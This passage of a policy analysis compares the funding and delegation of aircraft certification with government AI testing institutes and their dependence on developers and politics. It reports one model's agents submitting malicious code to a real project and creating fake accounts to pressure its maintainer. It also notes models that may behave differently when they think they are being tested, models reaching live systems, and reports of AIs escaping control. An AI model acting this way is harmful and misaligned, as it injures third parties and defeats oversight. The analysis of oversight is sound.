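| Taxpayers and users of aviation to authority | Roughly $10m | Little, if fees cover EASA's costs | Little, if charges cover the CAA's costs |

The European applicant probably spends a broadly similar amount on checkers, since it also does most of the checking. EASA's fee is a small share of the total.

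### Delegation as an unbilled fee

The $190 million is in effect a fee that manufacturers pay without the FAA billing them. If the agency's own staff did the designees' work, the government would have to pay them or charge the manufacturer for their time. Under delegation, the manufacturer pays for the labour directly. The FAA says designees act as its surrogates while being "paid by the manufacturers".

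Boeing's ODA unit has about 1,500 members. If each cost as much as an average employee of the FAA's safety organisation and worked full time on delegated tasks, Boeing would spend about $300 million a year on them, equal to four-fifths of the FAA's whole budget for aircraft certification. If they spent only half their time on those tasks, the share would be two-fifths.

In return the manufacturer gets faster approvals, as Boeing told GAO in 2004. But the FAA has less control over the labour than it would if it charged a fee. EASA can use its fees to hire a battery specialist, who will still be at EASA for the next project. The FAA cannot redirect Boeing's payroll this way. It can reject an engineer Boeing proposes, but the engineer's experience stays at Boeing.

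Delegation also keeps most of the cost out of the federal budget. A proposal to have FAA staff take back the work would look like hundreds of millions of dollars of new spending, even if the total cost of checking aircraft stayed the same. This makes it politically harder to reduce delegation, no matter how strong the safety argument for doing so.

In Europe the company's checking is not an unbilled fee in quite this sense, because the law makes it the company's own job.

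### Whether fees make the manufacturer a client

EASA gets about two-thirds of its budget from fees and charges, so it might hesitate to upset a large applicant. Its managers might also come to think of manufacturers as customers. The CAA already calls those who pay its charges "customers", and has set aside £6.3 million for a "Customer Experience & Modernisation" programme. Treating applicants as customers is harmless when it means issuing pilots' licences faster, but less so if it makes engineers reluctant to challenge a company's failure analysis.

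Defenders of fees reply that the manufacturer cannot bargain over them. EASA states that the European Commission sets its fees by regulation. The fees depend mainly on the aircraft's type and weight, and the company normally pays in advance. If EASA terminates a project, the company still owes the fee for the time until then. The company cannot offer more for an approval or apply to a rival European authority. One year's fee for the largest kind of airliner is also less than 2 percent of EASA's income from fees and charges.

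This is a good reply for a single project, but it is weaker for a company like Airbus, which pays for many projects and for its design organisation approval. EASA also collects an annual fee on certificates after it issues them, so it has some financial interest in approving designs. On the other hand, it earns about €7,900 a day from a large airliner it has not yet approved, which is a small financial reason to take longer. Neither incentive looks strong enough to influence an engineer's judgement.

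Industry has more influence over the general level of charges. The Commission's regulation states that fees should not jeopardise the competitiveness of European industry and that interested parties should be consulted before any change. In Britain, the CAA received 75 responses to its proposals for 2026/27. It then dropped a surcharge for paying monthly and postponed changes to its medical charges. These concessions were minor, but the same process could restrain the CAA's income on matters more important to safety.

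EU law has been stricter about voluntary payments than about fees. Under *Financial requirements* (2009), part of an earlier law governing EASA, the agency could accept voluntary contributions only if they did not compromise its independence and impartiality. The distinction makes sense because a donor, unlike an applicant, can stop paying when it dislikes a decision.

Manufacturers stand to lose much more money from delays than from fees. EASA charges €672,590 a year for a complex and significant change to an airliner of the 737-7's size, so the eight years and five months between that aircraft's first flight and its approval would have cost about €5.7 million in fees. Boeing took a $4.9 billion charge for postponing the 777X in October 2025. A company facing losses on that scale will press the authority to hurry, whoever pays for the review.

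### Fees when business is bad or booming

A slump in aviation is a more practical danger for a fee-funded authority. When flights first decline, manufacturers keep paying certification fees for open projects. But in a long slump like the one that began in 2020, they may cancel projects or postpone new ones, and EASA would still have to pay its specialists.

EASA keeps a reserve for such times. Its 2026 budget has €36.0 million in provisions, the heading that appears to hold its accumulated surplus from fees and charges. That is about 11 weeks of fee income, enough for a bad year but probably not for several. The agency also draws on the surplus for other purposes, as it did in June to pay for extra outsourced certification and oversight (EASA 2026).

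More applications bring EASA more money but not immediately more engineers, because the EU budget limits its number of posts, which rose from 685 to 700 in 2026. The fee regulation also lets EASA postpone work on a new application when demand is exceptionally high and the agency is short of staff. The applicant pays nothing until the work starts, so EASA gains no income by accepting more projects than it can handle.

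### Appropriations and political pressure

Because Congress funds the FAA, the agency can refuse Boeing an approval without losing income, which is the main argument for appropriations. But this funding also leaves the FAA exposed to politicians who want faster approvals, as the transportation secretary did in October 2026.

Manufacturers also lobby over the FAA's budget. In its letter, the AIA asks Congress to fund the certification service adequately, presumably because its members want faster approvals. This lobbying is welcome if the money pays for more FAA engineers, but it means that the regulated firms have some influence over the authority's resources even when its funding comes from appropriations.

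A tight budget can also make delegation more attractive. In its 2027 request, the FAA told Congress that it had "a growing backlog of aircraft certifications" and asked for 24 more posts in the certification service as part of a plan to increase oversight of manufacturers. Until Congress agrees, the FAA has to delegate more, make applicants wait, or take staff from other work. A fee-funded authority with the same backlog would at least have the applicants' fees, even if it could not hire straight away.

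### What happened during the shutdowns

If Congress fails to pass a budget in time, the FAA must stop most work that is not needed to protect life and property. Fortune (2019) reported that this halted work on certifying new aircraft during the 2018–19 shutdown, although some manufacturers' employees had legal authority to give approvals.

The next long shutdown began on 1 October 2025 and lasted six weeks. The FAA furloughed 11,322 of its 44,829 employees, according to *How the government shutdown is affecting the FAA* by the pilots' association AOPA. The Jakarta Post reported in *FAA plans to furlough 11000 employees in US government shutdown* (2025) that the agency had said certification would continue for the "operational safety functions" of commercial aeroplanes and engines.

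James Viola, who heads the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, described the effects to a Senate subcommittee that November (Viola, 2025, *Testimony of James A. Viola*). He said companies could not start new certification projects and could continue existing ones largely because the FAA had already delegated authority to them. The FAA could not fully appoint or oversee designees. Its staff could rarely travel, so they watched some tests by video, and a backlog of flight tests built up that Viola expected to delay projects for months.

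By this account, the shutdown weakened the FAA's supervision of tasks that industry already had, rather than giving industry new ones. That may be worse than delegating more under normal supervision, because nobody at the FAA had decided that the companies needed less supervision. The FAA did recall some staff for oversight and certification as the shutdown continued. Viola represents manufacturers, who want both delegation and a well-funded FAA. There seems to be no audit of how much oversight the agency missed.

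Some of the damage probably lasted longer than six weeks. The FAA's safety organisation had been hiring about 600 engineers, pilots, inspectors and other specialists, who had to wait. Viola said that a new certification engineer needs six to 12 months of training to become productive. Work also stopped on a rule about disclosing safety-critical information, the subject of one of the main reforms after the 737 MAX.

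Funding partly lapsed again in early 2026, and the FAA returned to a shutdown plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Shutdown Plan Calls for 10,000 Furloughs*. Under the Department of Transportation's *Plans for Operations During a Lapse in Annual Appropriations* (2026), the agency would continue to support the certification of commercial aeroplanes and engines, but would stop rulemaking, audits and evaluations.

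Congress could prevent this without introducing fees. Viola's association supports the Aviation Funding Stability Act of 2025, a bill that would let the FAA draw on the aviation trust fund during a shutdown. The bill seems sensible, since the fund already covers nearly all of the agency's operations and the FAA only lacks permission to keep spending from it.

### Whether the source of funding affects the results

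Fees do not obviously lead to better-paid staff. EASA's budget for staff in active employment averages about €156,000 for each of its 830 planned staff, including contract staff and seconded experts. The FAA's safety organisation budgets about $202,000 per employee. These averages cover different mixes of jobs and benefits, so they cannot show which authority pays an engineer more. Viola thought slow hiring was a serious handicap for the FAA, because companies can hire in days while the ordinary federal process can take months.

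No study seems to have isolated the effect of funding on the quality of certification. This would be difficult because the FAA and EASA also differ in their legal powers, their use of delegation and the companies they mainly oversee. Both approved the 737 MAX without understanding MCAS, but EASA relied partly on the FAA's work, so this is weak evidence about the effect of fees.

EASA's long review of the 737 MAX after the crashes is some evidence that an authority can depend on fees and still be strict with a manufacturer. But EASA does not mainly certify Boeing's designs. A better test would be whether EASA refuses or delays Airbus's requests as often as similar requests from smaller companies that pay it much less.

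## What government AI institutes depend on developers for

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models. The British and American institutes do not decide whether a company may release a model, so they have no certification work to delegate. They can still depend on the developer, because it has the model, the training records, and usually the computers that run the model.

The British government set up the UK AI Security Institute in 2023. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 President Trump told the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). The centre is now called the Center for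 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and, unlike the other two, helps enforce a law, the EU's 2024 AI Act.

The table shows who controls five things that each body needs.

| Input | UK institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Developer, by agreement | Developer, by agreement | Developer, but the Commission can demand access by law |
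| Information about training and safeguards | Developer, by agreement | Developer, by agreement | Developer, but the law requires it to keep records and supply them on request |
| Staff | Government | Government | Commission |
| Money | Government | Government | EU budget |
| Computing power | Government for models it can download; developer for most others | Same | Same |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute with enough chips can test one without asking the developer. A closed model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents. Unless the institute and the developer agree otherwise, the developer can see the testers' prompts and limit how often they send them. The British government promised its institute priority access to publicly funded supercomputers in 2023, but these help mainly with open-weight models and the institute's own research.

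### What a pre-release test involves

The developer usually gives the institute remote access to a nearly finished model. The testers measure what it can do, for example by asking it expert questions about pathogens or having it break into a simulated computer network. They also try to get around its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. Then they report to the developer, which decides what to fix.

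Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure, because testers learn little about whether a model can hack if it refuses to try. Testers therefore want a version with the safeguards off, and only the developer can supply one for a closed model. The developer also knows whether the version it releases is the one the institute tested.

Testers also need the developer to give them enough time and capacity to run many trials. If a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs, the testers can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000. For a model that handles a million similar tasks a day, that would still allow up to about 3,000 failures a day. More trials would lower this limit.

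In a written answer, a minister told Parliament that the British institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He said it works closely with companies to assess their safeguards and suggest improvements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. These results suggest that voluntary access can be very useful as long as developers grant it.

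### The June executive order

Under earlier agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

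President Trump created a second route with an executive order on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies must build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an electronic intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies. The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, and states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

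The order sets a maximum of thirty days and no minimum. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. Thirty days is probably enough to run automated hacking tests many times, but it is short for experiments with people, such as measuring whether a model helps novices with laboratory work.

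The benchmark also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service notes that major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to identify the risks.

The order gave the US centre only a small part. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency lead the work, and they have to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that the centre already did.

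*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The White House declined to publish it, and prominent organisations on the left and right asked for its release, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding outside assessors to catch the agency's mistakes. Some secrecy is useful because developers cannot easily train a model to pass a test they have never seen, but the government could publish the procedure and keep the questions secret.

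TechTarget questions whether the review will be voluntary in practice for companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts. Earlier in 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Other developers will have noticed that refusing this government can lose a company money. But that leverage belongs to the White House, and the centre's testers can use it only with White House agreement.

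### The halt to publication

The US centre used to publish some of its results, including serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to pause its public reports while they implemented the executive order. According to Gizmodo, these officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

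Budd, a Republican, asked the White House on 30 June to let the centre publish again. Congress began asking about the halt in August. The centre had still not resumed publishing by November, when the Associated Press (AP) described its condition in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), carried by ABC News. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

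Some critics fear that the centre will now change or tone down its findings to defer to the technology industry. That would be capture, but the halt itself is better evidence of political control. Silence protects developers from embarrassment, but it is not clear that any of them asked for the halt, and OpenAI was calling for a stronger centre at about the same time. Others told AP that being closer to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

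The British institute still publishes research, but the government does not always disclose which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release. The minister replied that the government gives no "running commentary", according to Parallel Parliament. So if the institute publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether the model did well, did badly or was never tested.

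### Whether a bad result can stop a release

The British institute cannot stop a release, even when its tests give a bad result. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee point out that the institute is not a regulator, and they list the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. They add that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

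In spring 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's Mythos model was substantially better at offensive hacking than any model it had tested before. The government sent business leaders an open letter about the growing threat, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). Anthropic had decided to hold back a full public release and give Mythos first to selected organisations looking for security flaws. If Anthropic had decided otherwise, the institute could only have tried to persuade the company to reconsider.

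The US centre has no such power either, but other parts of the American government have shown they can stop a release. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, it required the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied even to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day.

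On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies, and it lifted the directive less than three weeks after issuing it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the repeated changes of policy. The episode shows that the government can take a model off the market without a licensing system. But a bad test result would lead to a model's removal only if a senior official chose to act on it, and developers cannot know in advance how bad the result would have to be.

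In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, AP reported. Without monitoring, the pact adds little to what the companies already choose to do.

Trump also formed a task force called the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 9 October the task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. These reports could be more useful than the pact, because the government would hear about failures that no test had found. The government would still depend on the companies to notice the incidents and describe them accurately.

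### The dispute over British access

At the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to let their models be tested before release. Computer Weekly noted that by 2024 MPs were worried about reports that the institute could not get some of the models. Access seems to have improved after that, until September 2026.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It did not give the British institute the model before launch, although it reportedly gave access to similar American organisations. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos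 5.1, the FT reports*. That claim is hard to reconcile with the 2024 reports, unless those concerned lesser models or late access.

Anthropic did not explain its decision at the time. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. An official said this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The models affected included Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which the companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

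The dispute was short. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request and that developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, included no immediate comment from the White House or the companies.

The British institute therefore depends on the American government as well as on the developers, because a company willing to share a model may still withhold it at Washington's request. The institute could have tested the September models after their release, but not in time to suggest changes before the public began using them.

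The MPs' committee wants Parliament to give the government legal powers over model access. An earlier government response to MPs had promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, but this was meant to strengthen its "voluntary collaboration role", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. A legal right to demand models would help the institute get access from a developer that wants to sell in Britain. It would have helped much less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. The committee acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law.

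### Money and staff

Governments set the institutes' budgets, so they, rather than developers, are responsible for any shortage of money. AP puts the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The FAA's certification service has a budget about 38 times the US centre's.

With $10 million, the centre could either employ about 50 people for a year, at the average cost of an employee in the FAA's safety organisation, or rent about 380 AI chips around the clock for a year, at, say, $3 an hour each. The executive order does not solve this funding problem, because it relies on money that Congress has already appropriated.

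The people who know the most about advanced models usually learned it by working for a developer, and developers pay better than governments do. In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of the US centre, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director. Other staff have left too. A government that distrusts anyone who has worked for a developer will have few qualified candidates, but hiring such people freely means managing their ties to former employers and colleagues.

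Britain has done better at recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its institute with bringing top technical people into government despite lower salaries. These recruits may be able to do work there that they could not do at a company, and the institute's access to unreleased models is probably part of the attraction. If so, losing that access would eventually make recruiting harder.

People also move from government to the developers. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers how Matt Clifford could take a senior role at Anthropic and remain chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency. Clifford had earlier advised the Prime Minister on AI. Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made of conflicts of interest, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal. Officials who hope for a job at a developer have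 a reason not to offend it, though taking such a job does not prove that someone favoured the company while in government. Clifford's case does not involve the institute's own testers.

### What an institute can do by itself

Britain's AI Security Institute does not need permission to test open-weight models. It found that two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Knowing the gap gives the government early warning that a dangerous ability in a closed model may be freely available within months, but measuring it also required access to the closed models.

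The institute has also published a large study in the journal *Science* on how AI models persuade people, and non-profits in other countries use its testing software. The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so not all of its work is independent of developers.

The institute's investigation of its own accident is better evidence of what its staff can do. On 4 August 2026 the institute revealed that agents running Mythos 5 had tried to hack real targets, as Representative Casar's office noted in a letter to Anthropic. In the July test, the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and was running the model without its cyber safeguards. It said no harm resulted.

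The institute then replayed the scenario and published the results in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. The model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave worse when they think nobody is testing them.

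An organisation that can design such experiments does more than read the developer's reports. This one published findings that embarrassed both Anthropic and itself. Still, it was investigating its own mistake, and it could replay the scenario with the newer closed models only because it had access to them. Commercial testers can make the same mistake. Casar's letter describes tests in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm Irregular left models connected to the internet, and the models reached the live systems of three organisations.

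### The EU's legal powers

The EU AI Office has much stronger powers on paper. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation on training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request. The Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or restrict or withdraw the model.

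A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. An American aircraft manufacturer that conceals a system like MCAS risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

The Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. But developers can release a model without the Commission testing or approving it first. Because the developer supplies the documents, the AI Office needs staff who can tell when something important is missing.

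Improve the News' *EU pushes for access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* reports that the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin in August 2026. It also reports complaints that Anthropic would not share the original Mythos with EU regulators or European banks. The law applies to models that companies put on the European market, so the Commission has less power over a model that a developer offers only to American customers. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but the company had already launched Mythos 5.1.

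## How far the comparison between aviation and AI holds

The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the 747-400, but its engineers did not understand the flight management system and left the approval to Boeing's designees. Something similar could happen to AI institutes. The *drift claim* is that they will rely more and more on AI developers' people and data, until their own staff can no longer judge whether a developer's account of a model is right.

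The claim is about a change in dependence over time. An institute that cannot get a model is already dependent, but it has drifted only if it used to be able to do more. Drift would not amount to capture, because testers who no longer understand a model may still want to object to it. Drift also does not require delegation, since an institute could formally keep every task and still begin copying the developer's results because its own tests had fallen behind.

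### What would confirm or refute the drift claim

Headcount would not settle the matter, since the FAA has more than twice as many engineers as in 1980 and still hears complaints about missing expertise. It would be more useful to record these things every year:

- how many of an institute's main conclusions rest on tests its own staff designed and ran, and how many on the developer's results
- how many deliberately planted faults its staff find in a current model without the developer's help
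- how often it disagrees with a developer on technical grounds, and who turns out to be right
- whether its staff can explain an incident from their own records and experiments
- how long technical staff stay, and how recently they have worked on the most advanced models.

The drift claim would be right if most of these got worse over several years, and wrong if they held steady while models became much more capable.

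Planted faults are the best test because whoever planted them knows what the testers should find. For example, an outside group could train an open-weight model to hide an ability to write malware and give it to the institute among ordinary models. Suppose the testers found 16 of 20 such faults one year and 9 of 20 three years later. If their skill had not changed, a fall that large would happen by chance about one time in 40. The number of real vulnerabilities an institute reports is harder to interpret, because it could fall when testers get worse or when developers get better.

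After the Lion Air crash, FAA engineers searched their files for information about MCAS and found little, according to The New York Times' *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*. The British institute did much better in 2026, when it replayed an accident from its own testing and published the results. That is evidence against drift so far, but the institute is only three years old, and the FAA's expertise took decades to fall behind.

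An institute could also survey its staff. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports that in the FAA's 2020 survey, one employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons". In the certification service, 56 percent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's safety staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. Repeating such a survey every year would at least show whether opinion was getting worse.

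### How the two fields compare

| | Airliners | Advanced AI models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to refuse approval | The FAA and EASA can withhold a type certificate | The British and American institutes have none; the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Agreed standards | Detailed design rules and numerical limits on failures | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Speed of change | Several years to certify a new design | Several new models a year from one developer |
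| Number of firms | Boeing and Airbus dominate | Several leading developers, mostly American or Chinese |
| Accident investigation | Independent bodies such as the NTSB | No body with comparable standing |
| Liability | Manufacturers have paid heavily after crashes | Unsettled |
| International recognition | The FAA and EASA rely on much of each other's work | Some joint testing, but no comparable agreement |

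An authority that can refuse approval can use that power to get information. The FAA could withhold approval of the 737-7 until Boeing supplied its missing assumptions about pilots, whereas the British institute can only ask for information.

The lack of standards is a more basic problem, because an assessor can't say that a model has failed without a limit to judge it against. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, contrast AI regulation with aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They argue that no major AI framework specifies an acceptable risk in measurable terms or a way to verify that a system meets it. They propose that an authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers would then use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, without needing to see inside it.

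Separating the two stages is sensible because deciding what risk is acceptable is a political choice, while measuring the risk is a technical task. But the method suits narrow systems best. Levy and Perl demonstrate it on automatic braking, whereas a chatbot accepts almost any text. They cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in wording. The method also covers only accidental failures, not the deliberate attacks that make up much of what AI institutes test for.

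Testing alone could not demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's, because supporting a limit of one failure in a billion trials would take about three billion trials without a failure. Aircraft engineers reach such figures by combining the failure rates of separate parts, which requires knowing how the system can fail. There is no accepted way to do this for a large language model. Even in aviation the calculation can be badly wrong, as it was for the 787's battery.

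Levy and Perl also note that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the aviation software standard. But software can be dangerous without malfunctioning. In the two MAX crashes, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading much as Boeing had meant it to respond to a true one.

The speed of AI development would make drift faster. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best. In 1987 the FAA's certification workforce was three to five years behind industry. An AI institute that far behind would understand only models that no longer counted as frontier AI. But long experience matters less when the technology is new to everyone, so an institute could catch up faster than the FAA could by recruiting good people. It can also rerun an automated test on each new model,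 which is much cheaper than loading another wing until it breaks.

Drift should be slower in AI because there are several developers. An institute that tests more than one company's models can compare the companies' answers and use what it learns from one to question another. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had only one manufacturer to learn from, and only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme.

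Accident investigation affects whether anyone would notice drift. Much of the evidence about the FAA's weaknesses came from the NTSB and from inquiries after crashes. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, but it cannot compel a developer to hand over records or make its engineers available for interviews. An AI accident may also leave no physical evidence, and the developer holds most of the logs.

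Liability gives a company a reason to be careful even when its regulator is weak. This protection is uncertain in AI. Brundage and colleagues point out that courts have no settled standard of care for AI, and that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether. If developers do not expect to pay for failures, the public depends more on outside assessors.

International recognition of evaluations could save AI institutes work, but EASA's acceptance of the 737 MAX showed that such recognition is a limited safeguard. A second institute would add much more if it had its own access to the model and ran different tests.

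### Whether institutes are more or less dependent than the FAA

The institutes look less dependent on industry than aviation authorities do because they don't delegate approvals. OpenAI employees, for example, don't sign findings on behalf of the British government. The British institute's staff design their own tests and debate the results, so they keep the practice that FAA engineers lost when designees took over test plans and failure analyses.

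AI institutes look more dependent on industry than aviation authorities do, because the British and American institutes have no right of access. The FAA can refuse a certificate if Boeing does not cooperate, but an AI developer can decline to give an institute access. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside evaluators in late 2025 had no more access than an ordinary user, and that developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of tests that used non-public information.

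Both arguments are right. The FAA could demand almost any information but often lacked staff who could understand it. The British institute's staff are capable, but it cannot demand access to a model. That weakness is easier to fix, at least for models sold in Britain, because Parliament could create a right of access with one law but could not create expertise that way. A right of access is not enough by itself, though. Boeing never submitted its sensor analysis to the FAA, despite the agency's broad powers to demand information.

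If institutes had the power to approve models, they would have to decide on every model, probably against a deadline. They would be tempted to reduce the workload by letting developers' employees make some of the findings. The FAA gave workload as the reason for its own delegation. An approval power might therefore make access easier to get but also start the process that the drift claim describes.

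### Political control as the nearer threat

A rival view is that politicians are a more immediate threat to an institute's independence than industry is. The evidence for this is strong in the United States, where the administration has silenced the American centre and fired one of its directors. The centre had earlier published weaknesses it found in DeepSeek's models, so it is hard to see how silencing it would help DeepSeek's American competitors.

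Companies can still use political control to get what they want. A developer that cannot persuade an institute's testers may be able to persuade a minister or the White House. FAA staff complained of similar behaviour by manufacturers, who kept "going up the chain" until they got the answer they wanted. Distinguishing capture from political control would require looking at whom the interventions helped. If officials suppressed only the findings that embarrassed favoured companies, that would suggest capture, whereas political control would better explain the suppression of all findings.

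Political control could also cause drift. Good researchers may leave an institute that cannot publish, and outsiders cannot correct tests they never see. For the American centre, political control seems a more immediate danger than a slow loss of expertise to industry. The British institute still publishes, and its main concern is access.

### What writers on AI take from aviation

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, propose that governments set the results AI companies must achieve and require those companies to buy regulation from private firms. These firms would compete for customers under government oversight. Clark and Hadfield think markets would attract more money and talent to the problem than governments can. Clark worked at OpenAI at the time.

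The proposal for private AI regulators cites the 737 MAX and the credit rating agencies in the 2008 financial crisis as warnings about mixing public and private regulation. It cites the private certification of medical devices and the approved regulators of British lawyers as more hopeful examples. The private regulator would be a separate company from the AI developer, so its staff would not be in the position of an ODA unit member whose manager wants the aircraft delivered. But the developer would still choose and pay the regulator, which gives the regulator a reason to be lenient.

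Clark and Hadfield answer that the government would regulate the private regulators and hold them to results it chooses. This could work for frequent harms, such as fraud, because a lax regulator's customers would soon have worse records. It is much less convincing for rare disasters. US airlines had one passenger death in the nine years before the MAX was grounded, so a regulator judged on results would have looked excellent. The government would have to examine how each private regulator did its work, and for that it would need the same expertise it was relying on them to provide.

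*Certified Safe* (2024) borrows the FAA's procedure more directly. The scheme would cover any model whose training was to use more than a set amount of computing power:

1. Before training, the regulator authorises it, after the developer has predicted the model's capabilities and the two have agreed on safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator writes a certification basis, which lists the requirements for this model, and the developer plans an experiment for each.
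3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator decides whether the results meet the requirements.
4. If they do, the regulator issues conditions for deployment and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

The early start is the best part of the scheme, because problems are easier to fix before a design is finished. The regulator's staff would also get to know the model during its development. *Certified Safe* acknowledges several difficulties, including secret use of a model inside the company, requirements that nobody yet knows how to write, and experiments that may not show what they are meant to show. Computing power may also be a poor measure of danger, and the process could slow innovation.

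The comparison is weakest for the requirements and experiments. An airliner's certification basis consists mostly of established rules, whereas nearly all of an AI model's would be special conditions. The special conditions for the 787's battery prohibited the hazard that later occurred, but they didn't prevent it.

*Certified Safe* also overstates the FAA's success. It cites a total of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That total excludes the 346 people who died on the two MAX flights because foreign airlines operated them, but the FAA had certified the aircraft. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also deserve much of the credit for the low number of deaths.

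### Did Boeing certify 96 percent of the MAX's parts?

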